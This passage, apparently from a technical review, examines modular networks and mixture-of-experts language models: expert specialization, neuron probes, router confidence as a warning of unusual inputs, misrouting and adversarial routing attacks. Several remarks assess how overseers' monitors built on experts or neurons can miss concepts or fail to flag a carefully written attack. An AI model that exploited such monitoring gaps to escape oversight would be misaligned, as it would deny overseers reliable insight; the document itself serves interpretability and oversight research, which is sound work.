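| All weights | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
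| All except those needed for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
| Only those needed for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 1 percent. The network was clearly specialized, but it divided its work by the location of the inputs rather than by operation. Neither set of weights could do the other's sum, so the duplication provided no backup. An observer who labeled one set "addition" would be wrong to expect the network to use it for every addition.

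Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because a network must bring different inputs to the shared module in the same format. In a standard network, the same weights both move and transform information, so information that takes two routes to a module will usually arrive in different forms. A modular architecture can solve this problem with routing, but someone has to design that routing.

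The lack of reuse also appeared in a language task called SCAN, in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Csordás and colleagues took networks that had learned all the commands and kept only the weights needed for a smaller set. This set included "jump" alone and combinations with other verbs, but no combinations with "jump". If the networks had a general way to process "twice", the remaining weights should still have handled "jump twice". Instead, accuracy on the omitted combinations fell sharply in both a recurrent network and a transformer. The networks had evidently stored some combinations separately, even though one rule would have covered them all.

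In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Csordás and colleagues found weights that mattered almost only for one class. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on the others, as theory predicts for a dedicated code.

If reuse matters for new combinations, a measure of reuse should predict which networks will handle them. *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, proposes such a measure, the Compositional Modularity Index (CMI), which captures how consistently a network's internal activity responds to a change in one component of the input. For example, replacing "jump" with "walk" should have the same effect on the activity in "jump twice" as in "jump left". The paper estimates the index by activation patching, which copies activity from one input into the network's processing of another to find out what that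 activity does.

They also prove a limit on how much worse a network can do on new combinations. If its index on the training data is at least $\mathcal{M}_0$, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \text{gap}_{\text{familiar}} + O(1-\mathcal{M}_0) + \text{statistical terms}$$

A gap is the difference between performance on training data and on other data, which can be either new combinations or more examples of the familiar kind. The *O* notation leaves a constant unspecified. With an index of 0.9, a constant of 1 would limit the extra loss of accuracy to 10 percentage points, but a constant of 5 would allow a loss of up to 50 points.

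Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measured the index in four transformer architectures on SCAN and on COGS, another test of new combinations in language, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the index and accuracy on new combinations. Four architectures and two tests give only eight pairs, too few for the reported significance level, so the calculation presumably includes several measurements of similar networks. The correlation also does not show that raising a network's index would make it generalize better. Still, the index can be computed without examples of the new combinations, so it could help overseers predict behavior on untested inputs. It also measures how a network responds rather than how it is wired, so it does not treat separate wiring as proof of separate functions.

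### Damage to small modules

These tests of new combinations don't show whether modules still work when their connections are damaged. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, using chains of modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. The networks solved memory tasks, such as deciding whether the number of ones among the last several bits was odd or even. Hamidi and colleagues then randomly changed the connections between the modules.

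Networks with small modules lost more accuracy than networks with large ones. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to greater redundancy in large modules, which fits the earlier example of a signal spread over sixteen units. But they kept the total size of the change the same for all modules. Two 80-neuron modules have 16 times as many connections between them as two 20-neuron modules, so each connection between the larger modules changed about a quarter as much. Part of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from how they measured damage.

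Among networks with modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the source of the connections also mattered. Networks that got their connections from a small second network, which produced simple, repetitive patterns, withstood the changes better than networks that learned their connections directly. The results show that small modules can be fragile, but not that modular networks are more fragile than monolithic ones of the same size, because all the networks in the study were modular.

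### When modules and task do not match

In all the successful modular networks, the modules matched the familiar parts that the test data recombined. Mason and colleagues used one module per corruption and tested new sequences of corruptions. Qian and colleagues used one pathway per input and tested new pairs of input values. To learn how much this match matters, researchers need to test modules that divide the task in the wrong way.

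*Systematic Generalization* (2018) comes closest. It compared networks that answered questions about the positions of objects in images, using the same kinds of modules in different arrangements. In a tree, two modules could each find one object, and a third could compare their positions regardless of what the objects were. In a chain, the modules worked one after another. The tree generalized very well to new questions. The chain generalized poorly, and worse than ordinary networks without modules, although it had little trouble learning the answers when all the questions appeared in training. Giving each module in the chain direct access to the image raised its performance to about the level of the ordinary networks.

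The tree's success depended on the researchers supplying the right arrangement. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) cautions that this rules out a direct comparison between such networks and non-modular ones. The results of Mason and colleagues have the same problem.

The experiment with trees and chains changed the modules but kept the structure of the task. A network in use is more likely to keep its modules while the structure of the data changes, and none of these studies tested that case. Qian and colleagues tried a task that mixed two of the four inputs before applying the curves. With the special penalty, their network combined those two inputs in its first layer and kept four separate pathways after that. But it learned this task from scratch, so it could fit its modules to the new structure. A direct test would be to train modules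 on one structure, freeze them, and then use data in which the answer depends on an interaction between inputs that the modules keep apart, as in the earlier example of color and shape.

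## What the experts in mixture-of-experts language models specialize in

Developers build mixture-of-experts (MoE) models to save computation, so any specialization among the experts is a by-product. In most of the modular networks discussed so far, by contrast, researchers chose the modules or the task that the modules had to divide. Researchers have given conflicting descriptions of what MoE experts specialize in, including domains such as medicine or law, particular tokens, and narrow tasks such as closing brackets. The answer matters for oversight because monitoring or deleting an expert is useful if it handles only medical text, but not if it handles commas in any kind of text.

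### Single neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues looked for readable neurons in six MoE models and six dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. They chose 58 concepts, such as nouns, function calls in code, words containing a digit, and superscripts in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics). For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and trained probes limited to between 1 and 64 neurons. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall *R* (the share of true cases that it finds):

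$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the MoE models, probes with a single neuron often did almost as well as probes with many. In the dense models, single-neuron probes did much worse, and adding neurons narrowed the gap. Neurons were also cleaner in models with sparser routing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 6 percent of its experts active, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, with 25 percent. The number of active parameters doesn't explain the difference between MoE and dense models, since OLMoE-1B-7B, with 1 billion active parameters, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, with 7 billion.

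However, the comparison favors MoE models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the whole model, and tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Mixtral has 256 experts, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, and three quarters of those are used for training, so fewer than 80 are left for testing. The best of thousands of scores on such small samples is partly luck, and Herbst and colleagues don't mention using separate data to select the best expert. Sparser models have more experts and fewer tokens for each, so luck could produce part of the trend toward cleaner neurons.

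The router's filtering can also raise the score. If 90 percent of the tokens that reach an expert are nouns, a probe that always predicts "noun" has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron's activation. Herbst and colleagues balanced the examples before the filtering and don't report rebalancing them afterwards. Testing the dense models on the same filtered tokens would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons.

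An overseer may not care whether the router or the neuron detects a concept, because both are visible. Missed cases matter more, but the score ignores every example of a concept that the router sent to other experts. If the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B spread a concept's tokens evenly over a layer's experts, a monitor that watched only the best expert would see one in sixteen of those tokens. Most of the 58 concepts are also surface features that simple text-matching rules can find, so the results do not show that single neurons reveal deception or dangerous knowledge.

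### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe each expert in a sentence. They measured an expert's influence on a token as $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, its gate weight multiplied by the size of its output. They gave a language model 20 short passages in which an expert had the most influence, along with the tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and had it write a label. The same language model, in a separate role, then judged whether the label fitted 20 new passages, half from that expert and half from other experts in its layer. Most labels scored above 0.8.

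The labels mostly describe narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes terms from role-playing games. To check such descriptions, Herbst and colleagues sorted the model's vocabulary into 5,000 clusters of related tokens. They then measured how far each expert's mix of clusters differed from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

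| Expert's label, in short | Tokens the expert receives | Tokens the expert promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Closes brackets in LaTeX | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Completes terms from role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Handles names from non-Western cultures | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The bracket and game experts specialize in what they produce, so an observer who looked only at the tokens they receive would find little remarkable about them. Herbst and colleagues also argue that experts in late layers specialize in tasks rather than domains, since scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. That argument is weaker than the examples. Merging clusters can only hide differences, so finer clusters will nearly always give higher scores.

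To test whether the labels predict behavior, the researchers wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE. In each sentence, the labeled expert should help produce a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert ranked among the top eight contributors to the expected word. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, so this ranking shows little more than that the router chose the expert. But a randomly chosen expert would be active only 12.5 percent of the time, so the labels did predict routing. The control sentences are weaker evidence, because the labeled experts were inactive on 80 percent of them, while random experts would be inactive on 87.5 percent.

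A more serious problem is that the labels describe each expert's most extreme cases. Herbst and colleagues processed 2 million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000. The language model wrote each label from 20 of the 40 passages where the expert had the most influence, and the 10 test passages from that expert came from the same 40. Herbst and colleagues report that the router sends the role-playing expert mainly common words such as "and", "of" and "into".

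One failed label suggests that this method can miss some of what an expert does. The language model described an expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.", but the label scored only 0.46. The expert also completed the first letters of words such as "jungle", file paths, and web addresses.

### Experts with several unrelated jobs

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that such mixtures are normal. Text contains far more narrow topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many. The paper gives two reasons to expect these topics to be unrelated rather than to form a single domain. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, just as sparse features can share dimensions. Second, the penalty for uneven use of experts pushes the router to spread a document's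 tokens over many experts, even if the whole document is about one topic.

To test this, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the features that most influenced the router to choose each expert. They took the top 20 features for each expert and grouped the descriptions of all features into about 50 clusters by meaning. A pure domain expert would have all its features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random features, but far from confined to a single domain. The method may exaggerate this variety because it assigns each feature to only one expert, even if the feature helps select several experts for the same domain.

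One randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and mathematical notation, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. No short label covers all of these, so Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples from 45 features per expert, grouped by feature, and asked it to describe every distinct pattern. A second model used the description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. The expert was active in 15 percent of them. On a sample of 150 passages, the second model agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

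| Basis of the prediction | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "active" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| A label from the passages where the expert has most influence | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| A description built from SAE features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The influence-based labels come from a method by Herbst and colleagues, and most scored above 0.8 in their own tests on OLMoE. Part of the drop comes from the mix of positive and negative examples. In a test with equal numbers of each, answering "active" every time scores 0.67. A label that fits 80 percent of positive cases and 20 percent of negative ones scores 0.8 on such a test, but only about 0.55 when 15 percent of cases are positive. The new test also used a stricter standard for a match and drew its positive cases from the expert's ordinary activity. For 19 percent of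 OLMoE's experts, the influence-based label was so narrow that it scored zero.

An overseer who wants to predict when an expert will be active should therefore prefer the longer descriptions. But even these are too inaccurate to use as an alarm, and they become harder to read as they cover more features.

### How readable neurons can coexist with an unreadable role

An expert can have no clear role even if each of its neurons has a single meaning. For example, an expert might have four neurons, one each for injuries, diodes, code punctuation and brand names. The router computes only one score for the whole expert, and that score is high if any of the four is present. If all four are equally common, an overseer who treats the expert as an alarm for medical text will be wrong three times out of four, but could avoid this mistake by reading the injury neuron.

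Assigning unrelated topics to the same expert may even make its neurons easier to interpret. Lasy and colleagues point out that features compete for space only with other features that the router sends to the same expert. If injuries and diodes rarely appear together, one expert can handle both with little interference. Giving that expert a role that a person could name would not improve the routing.

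A neuron inside an expert may also look easier to interpret than it is. Suppose a neuron responds to both injuries and Spanish verbs, but the router never sends Spanish verbs to its expert. The neuron will then appear to respond only to injuries in every probe. That description could become wrong if unusual inputs changed which tokens the router sent to the expert.

### What the router responds to

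Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing through the geometry of the model's activations. As described earlier, the router's scores for a token are $W_r\,x$, a fixed matrix times the token's list of numbers *x*, or hidden state. For any two hidden states,

$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_r \rVert\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the most that the router can stretch any difference. Tokens with nearly identical hidden states must therefore get nearly identical scores, and usually the same experts. Wang and colleagues proved a tighter version of this limit and confirmed the pattern in five models.

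Dissimilar hidden states can also lead to similar expert use. The router in Qwen3-30B-A3B turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 128 scores, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting the scores. The paper's abstract describes similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but they are only sufficient. An overseer who sees two inputs activate the same experts therefore cannot conclude that the model represents them in the same way.

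This account explains why experts can seem to specialize in domains. Wang and colleagues compared web text with mathematical text. Passages from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states than passages from the same collection, and passages with less similar hidden states tended to use less similar experts.

At a finer scale, the pattern was hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues examined which experts three MoE models used to process solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they found the smallest group of experts that handled 80 percent of the tokens. They measured the overlap between two groups by dividing the number of experts the groups shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The groups overlapped by about 60 percent for solutions to the same problem by different models, and by about as much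 for solutions to different problems by the same model. They overlapped considerably more for repeated solutions to one problem by one model.

Who wrote the solution therefore mattered about as much as which problem it solved. But every text was a solution to a mathematics problem, so the result does not show that experts ignore subject matter. The overlap could still be greater within mathematics than between mathematics and poetry.

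Similar routing on two prompts also did not predict similar routing on their answers. Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain or mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in each pair. When it answered, its expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

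In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. When Wang and colleagues removed all but 12 of the 32 experts from the last two layers, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10 percent on prompts. It rose much more on answers, so the removed experts mattered there. This difference may be specific to gpt-oss-20b, which begins its answers with a nearly fixed opening. ERNIE-4.5, which does not produce such reasoning output, did not show a comparable effect. Either way, an overseer should record expert use throughout the answer, not just while the model reads the prompt.

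### Router confidence as a warning of unusual inputs

The router may be more useful for detecting that an input is unusual than for identifying its subject. Wang and colleagues measured the router's confidence on a text of *T* tokens as

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_e\, \mathrm{softmax}(W_r x_t)_e$$

The softmax turns the scores for a token into probabilities that add up to 1, and the formula averages each token's highest probability. Confidence is 1/32, or about 0.03, if a layer has 32 experts with equal scores, and close to 1 if one expert scores far above the rest for every token.

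One experiment compared 16 passages of web text with versions whose tokens were either shuffled or reversed. The router was less confident on the scrambled versions. Training aligns the router with the directions in which ordinary hidden states vary most. The hidden states of reversed text lay less along those directions, which makes the router's scores for the experts closer to equal.

This signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the scores anyway, and it can be used without knowing what the experts do. But scrambled text is an extreme case that simpler methods could also catch. Wang and colleagues report average confidence, but not how many unusual inputs a detector would catch or how often it would raise false alarms. Fluent text about an unfamiliar subject, or a carefully written attack, might not lower confidence at all.

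### Neurons for a subject, spread over many experts

Zhou and colleagues looked for domain specialization in neurons instead of experts. They scored the importance of neuron *i* for a collection of text as

$$I_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g(x_t)\,a_i(x_t)\big)^2}$$

Here $a_i(x_t)$ is the neuron's activity on token *t*, $g(x_t)$ is the gate weight of its expert (zero if the router does not choose that expert), and $w_i$ is the list of weights through which the neuron affects the expert's output. A neuron scores highly if it contributes a lot to the output, regardless of what it responds to.

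The overlaps mentioned earlier, 58 to 74 percent within a domain and 15 to 24 percent between domains, compare the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer. Random sets of that size would overlap by about 6 percent. The router alone could have produced this pattern by sending different domains to different experts, so Zhou and colleagues tested that explanation. If only routing mattered, the neurons inside an expert would rank in the same order for every domain. If an expert contributed 100 neurons to the medical set and 60 to the code set, all 60 would then be among the 100. The actual overlap between domains was well below what this predicts, so domains also differ in which neurons they use within the experts they share.

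The neurons important to a domain are concentrated in some experts, but not enough to make an expert a good target for editing. At the same 6.25 percent level, the 10 percent of experts with the most neurons for a domain held 42 to 74 percent of them, depending on the model. Deleting those experts would leave at least a quarter of the domain's important neurons in place and would remove neurons that other domains use.

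The sets of neurons also depend on the format of the text. On average across all set sizes, neurons found with multiple-choice questions and neurons found with ordinary text on the same subject overlapped by 35 percent, while neurons found with two samples in the same format overlapped by 61 to 67 percent. A monitor built from medical exam questions could therefore miss many of the neurons the model uses in a medical conversation.

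Training can also make a list of important neurons out of date. In OLMoE, the importance rankings from the first and last checkpoints of pretraining had a correlation of only 0.34. Later training changed the rankings much less, but the first round of fine-tuning on example answers still had an effect. In a second model, Instella, the rankings before and after that round had a correlation of 0.85. An overseer would need to check the list again after this fine-tuning.

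### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the dispute over domains, tokens and tasks comes from measuring different things. The 60 percent overlap from Wang and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 58 to 74 percent from Zhou and colleagues, because the first is an overlap of experts, the second is an overlap of neurons, and the formulas differ. If two groups of eight experts share six, their overlap is 60 percent by Wang and colleagues' formula (six of the ten distinct experts) and 75 percent by Zhou and colleagues' (six of eight). The 60 percent is also an overlap within one domain, since all the solutions were mathematical.

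Token identity explains part of routing, more in some models than in others and most in early layers. In a middle layer of OLMoE, a table of which experts each token usually activates predicted routing with an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.74 for SAE features. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Wang and colleagues found that the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in everyday text and in code in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, but less so in later layers.

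The evidence on whether experts specialize by domain is harder to reconcile. Lasy and colleagues divided a large text collection into 16 sources, such as scientific papers and code, and found that most experts in gpt-oss-20b received no more than a proportional share of each. Zhou and colleagues found clearer preferences in six other models. Experts with unusually many neurons for a domain received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the routing for that domain than for others. The two studies may differ because of their models, choice of domains or methods. Applying both methods to the same model would be a more direct test. Both studies suggest that experts can favor one domain while still processing text from others.

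Researchers disagree about whether one sentence can describe an expert. Herbst and colleagues attribute failed labels mainly to the language model that wrote them, whereas Lasy and colleagues attribute them to experts that perform several functions. The tests on ordinary routing favor Lasy and colleagues. A short label can still summarize an expert's strongest effects well, which helps explain why a model produced a certain word but not what else would change if the expert were missing.

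How developers train a model may determine how far its experts specialize in domains. Some training penalizes uneven use of experts within small batches of text. Each batch may cover only a few topics, so the penalty discourages the router from sending all the text on a topic to the same experts. Wang and colleagues offer a related mathematical explanation, in which balancing trains the router to ignore what the tokens in a batch have in common. They cite an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches lose their domain specialization. Developers can also encourage specialization. EMO's training, for example, produces groups of experts that match subjects people recognize.

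## How mixture-of-experts models hold up when routing or inputs change

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can fail even when one of its experts would handle a token well, because the router may send the token to experts that learned little from similar text. This failure is called misrouting. If a model had separate experts for medicine and law, the router might send an oddly worded question about a drug to the legal expert, and the model would answer badly despite having the medical knowledge. A dense model has no router, so it can't fail this way. Misrouting should do more harm when the experts differ more, so it is one way that specialization could make a model brittle.

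### Better experts that the router does not choose

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested how often a trained router misses a better choice of experts. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they tried 32 alternatives to the eight experts chosen in the last MoE layer, each a set of eight sampled from the highest-scoring experts. They counted a set as better if it made the solution's next token more probable.

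For 79 percent of tokens, the alternative sets of experts gave the next token an average probability above 0.9, so the choice of experts hardly mattered. The router did worse on the 7 percent of tokens where this average was 0.5 or less. Its choice gave the next token a probability of 0.40 on average, compared with 0.61 for the best set of experts. The router's choice was the best of the 33 sets on only 0.8 percent of these tokens, while a random pick would be best about 3 percent of the time. Three other models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 12 to 25 percentage points.

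However, choosing the best of 33 sets after seeing the answer will produce a gap even if no set is better in general. If a solution could continue equally well with "so" or "thus", and the model happened to write "so", whichever set favors "so" will look best. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the next token was a lucky choice.

The way developers train routers makes some misrouting likely. Let $C$ be the prediction error on a token, $s_j$ the router's score for expert *j*, and $h$ the combined output of the chosen experts. Then

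$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_h C \cdot (E_j(x) - h) & \text{if the router chose expert } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training raises a chosen expert's score if moving the layer's output toward that expert's output would reduce the error. The derivative of the error with respect to every other expert's score is zero, so the error provides no information about whether those experts would have done better. The penalty for uneven use doesn't provide this information either, because it depends on how often the router uses each expert, not on how well the expert predicts.

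Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router to choose the better sets more often. Two models became slightly more likely to solve competition problems when given many attempts, but the evidence that retraining repaired the routing is mixed. On text written by the original model, the new router chose the best set for 1.9 percent of the difficult tokens, up from 0.6 percent, but the average probability of the correct token fell from 37.5 to 35.0 percent. Part of that fall may be because a slightly different group of tokens counted as difficult.

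### Text in other languages

Changing the input language is a more natural test of misrouting. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models, all trained mainly on English, routed the same passages in different languages. Models tended to do worse at reading comprehension in a language if its text used different experts in the middle layers than the English version did. The correlation between this difference and comprehension ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE, but only from −0.4 to −0.6 in gpt-oss-20b.

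To test whether routing caused some of the problem, the researchers identified middle-layer experts that were much more active on English mathematics problems than on general English text. They then raised the router's scores for those experts, or forced the router to choose them, while the model solved mathematics problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5 to 58.9 percent in Phi-3.5-MoE, and from 68.9 to 71.5 percent in gpt-oss-20b. On medical questions, the gains were about 1 point or less.

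These models therefore had useful experts that their routers underused in other languages. But Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 95.2 percent in English, so correcting the routing closed only a small part of the gap with English. Bandarkar and colleagues also had to tune the method for each model, and applying it to slightly different layers reduced accuracy.

Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, describe routers as brittle under distribution shift because developers usually freeze them after training. Their method stores the expert choices that work best on a reference set of text and reuses them for similar tokens, relying on the original router when it finds no similar case. The method outperformed the unmodified model and was competitive with fine-tuning. Because the reference set also gives the system new information, the gain does not show how much misrouting the original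 model had.

### Training experts for tokens they might receive

Improving the router is one response to misrouting, and making the wrong experts less bad is another. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, tried the second approach. Their method estimates how much of the model's error to attribute to each expert, then gives more weight in training to experts with high attributed errors:

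$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} g_i(x_t)\,\lVert E_i(x_t)\rVert\, C_t, \qquad \mu_i \leftarrow \frac{e^{\mu_i + \eta\hat{\ell}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j + \eta\hat{\ell}_j}}$$

Here $C_t$ is the error on token *t*, so an expert is assigned a larger share of the error if it has a large gate weight and a large output. $\hat{\ell}_i$ is a running average of $\ell_i$ over recent batches, $\mu_i$ is the expert's weight, and η controls how strongly the weights respond. Training minimizes the sum of $\mu_i \ell_i$ over all experts and layers.

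The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 0.6625 to 0.6767 in a model with 10.3 billion parameters, and from 0.5403 to 0.5523 in a model with 746 million. In the smaller model, the loss attributed to the worst expert fell by 2 percent, while the mean loss across experts barely changed.

Much of this benefit may come from reweighting tokens rather than from strengthening weak experts. With η = 0.01 in the formula, an expert whose average attributed error is one unit higher than another's gets only about 1 percent more weight, and the difference does not build up over time. All experts therefore keep nearly equal weights unless the attributed errors are very large. The formula also includes the size of the expert's output, so the method changes how much each token counts in training. When Teng and colleagues removed that factor in the smaller model, the average on five benchmarks was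 0.6138, compared with 0.6263 for the full method and 0.6096 for ordinary training.

To test robustness, Teng and colleagues forced every token to use experts from the middle of the router's ranking instead of the top. The loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249 in the ordinary model and from 3.182 to 7.071 in the robust one, so the robust model's increase was 4.3 percent smaller. In both models, the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 4 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The robust model was still extremely sensitive to such extensive misrouting.

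They also tested the models on 60,000 examples from six families of benchmarks that did not appear in training. Loss varied less across experts in the robust model, with a standard deviation 2.1 percent lower, but the model's mean loss was slightly higher (3.157 against 3.151).

Specialization and robustness to misrouting both increased, though the gain in robustness was small. The router's choice of expert gave 12.9 percent more information about the subject of the text, and experts' average advantage on their preferred subject grew by 30.2 percent. A model can therefore become more specialized without becoming more fragile to misrouting.

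### Attacks that change the routing

A small change to an input can switch a token from one expert to another, which might give attackers an easy target. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analyzed this risk in a simplified layer where every expert contributes in proportion to its routing probability. Suppose two experts have outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$ and equal probabilities, and the router computes their scores with weight vectors $s_1$ and $s_2$. A small change to the input can then alter the output, through the routing alone, at a rate of up to

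$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\lvert f_1 - f_2\rvert\,\lVert s_1 - s_2\rVert$$

If two experts output 1 and −1, a small shift in the router's scores changes their combined output 20 times as much as if they output 1 and 0.9. This effect almost disappears when the router strongly prefers one expert, so differences between experts make the model brittle mainly near the boundary where the router switches between them.

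Specialization can also make a model harder to attack. Suppose the data fall into *E* groups that lie at right angles to one another, and each group has its own linear expert. In the ideal case, an attacker's small change to the input moves an expert's output only 1/√*E* as far as it would move a single linear model's output, or half as far with four experts. The single model has to combine the weights for all groups, so an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

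Puigcerver and colleagues attacked two vision transformers trained to classify ImageNet photographs, one dense and one a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 32 experts in every second layer. The MoE model made fewer errors across a wide range of attack strengths, and it still did after both models had undergone adversarial training. However, it used 12.4 billion operations per image, compared with 8.9 billion for the dense model, and it was also more accurate on clean images (an error rate of 17.8 percent, against 19.3 percent). A dense model about as accurate as the MoE model needed 17.9 billion operations.

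In one layer, the standard attack changed the selected experts by up to about 20 percent and a stronger attack by up to about 50 percent, yet the MoE model kept its advantage. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts on either side of a routing boundary produce similar outputs, though they did not compare those outputs directly. If they are right, the model resists attacks partly because neighboring experts are interchangeable, and making experts as different as possible would therefore be risky.

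Teng and colleagues found large losses under forced misrouting, which seems to conflict with this, but their test was much harsher. They replaced the best experts for every token with ones the router ranked far lower, whereas an attack tends to swap experts whose scores were already close.

A later test suggests that the experts can be a bigger weakness than the router. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) attacked image classifiers with four experts and measured each component's accuracy. The router stayed above 50 percent, but the experts fell below 4 percent on CIFAR-10 and below 30 percent on Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect router would not have protected these models.

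### Images from new domains

MoE models have also done well under covariate shift. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners*, added experts to two late layers of a small vision transformer. They used eight image datasets whose training and test images came from different sources, such as photographs and sketches. The MoE version beat the plain transformer on all eight, by 0.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

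Li and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from specialization. An elephant in a cartoon may not have gray skin, but it still has a trunk and large ears, so a network with experts for separate visual attributes should recognize it. In bird images, they found that experts favored particular body parts and that the left and right wings went to the same expert.

Another of their experiments gives less support to the idea that experts help especially with unfamiliar images. They trained networks only on paintings, then tested them on paintings and five other kinds of image. The MoE version beat the plain transformer by 0.3 points on paintings and by about 0.5 points on average on the other five. It also had more parameters, so the comparison cannot show that specialization caused either gain.

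### A model trained to work with few experts

If experts are truly specialized, a model should be able to lose most of them and still do well on one subject. Wang and colleagues designed EMO, the model whose expert groups match recognizable subjects, to pass this test. During training, all tokens in a document have to choose their experts from the same limited pool. If $p_t$ lists the router's probabilities for token *t*, the pool for a document of *T* tokens is

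$$\mathcal{D} = \mathrm{TopK}_d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The router averages its probabilities over the document and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities, and picks the top experts for each token as usual. Most documents stick to one subject, so experts that often share a pool tend to learn related material without anyone having to label the subjects.

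Computing the usual penalty for uneven expert use over only a few documents conflicted with this rule and made training unstable. Wang and colleagues fixed this by measuring expert use over many documents at once, so that different documents could use different experts while total use stayed balanced.

They also had to vary the size of the pool. They first tried a fixed pool of 32 experts, then chose a random size for each document, from the number of experts active per token up to all the routed experts. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on MMLU when the researchers kept different numbers of experts:

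| Experts kept | Fixed pool of 32 | Random pool size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.6% | 33.7% |
| 16 | 34.4% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 36.6% | 37.0% |
| 64 | 35.6% | 37.7% |
| All 128 | 33.6% | 38.1% |

The fixed-pool model was less accurate with all its experts available than with 32, because it had adapted to one pool size. Varying the pool size during training removed this weakness without hurting performance at 32 experts.

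For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. They set aside questions from each subject, usually several hundred, to find the experts with the highest routing probabilities, then deleted the rest. When they kept 25 percent of the experts, EMO lost about 1 point and the standard model about 10. With 12.5 percent, the losses were about 3 and 15 points, respectively. On MMLU, where guessing scores about 25 percent, a loss of 15 points would leave the standard model barely better than chance.

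The full EMO model is close to the standard one, but slightly behind on most tests:

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests of generated answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

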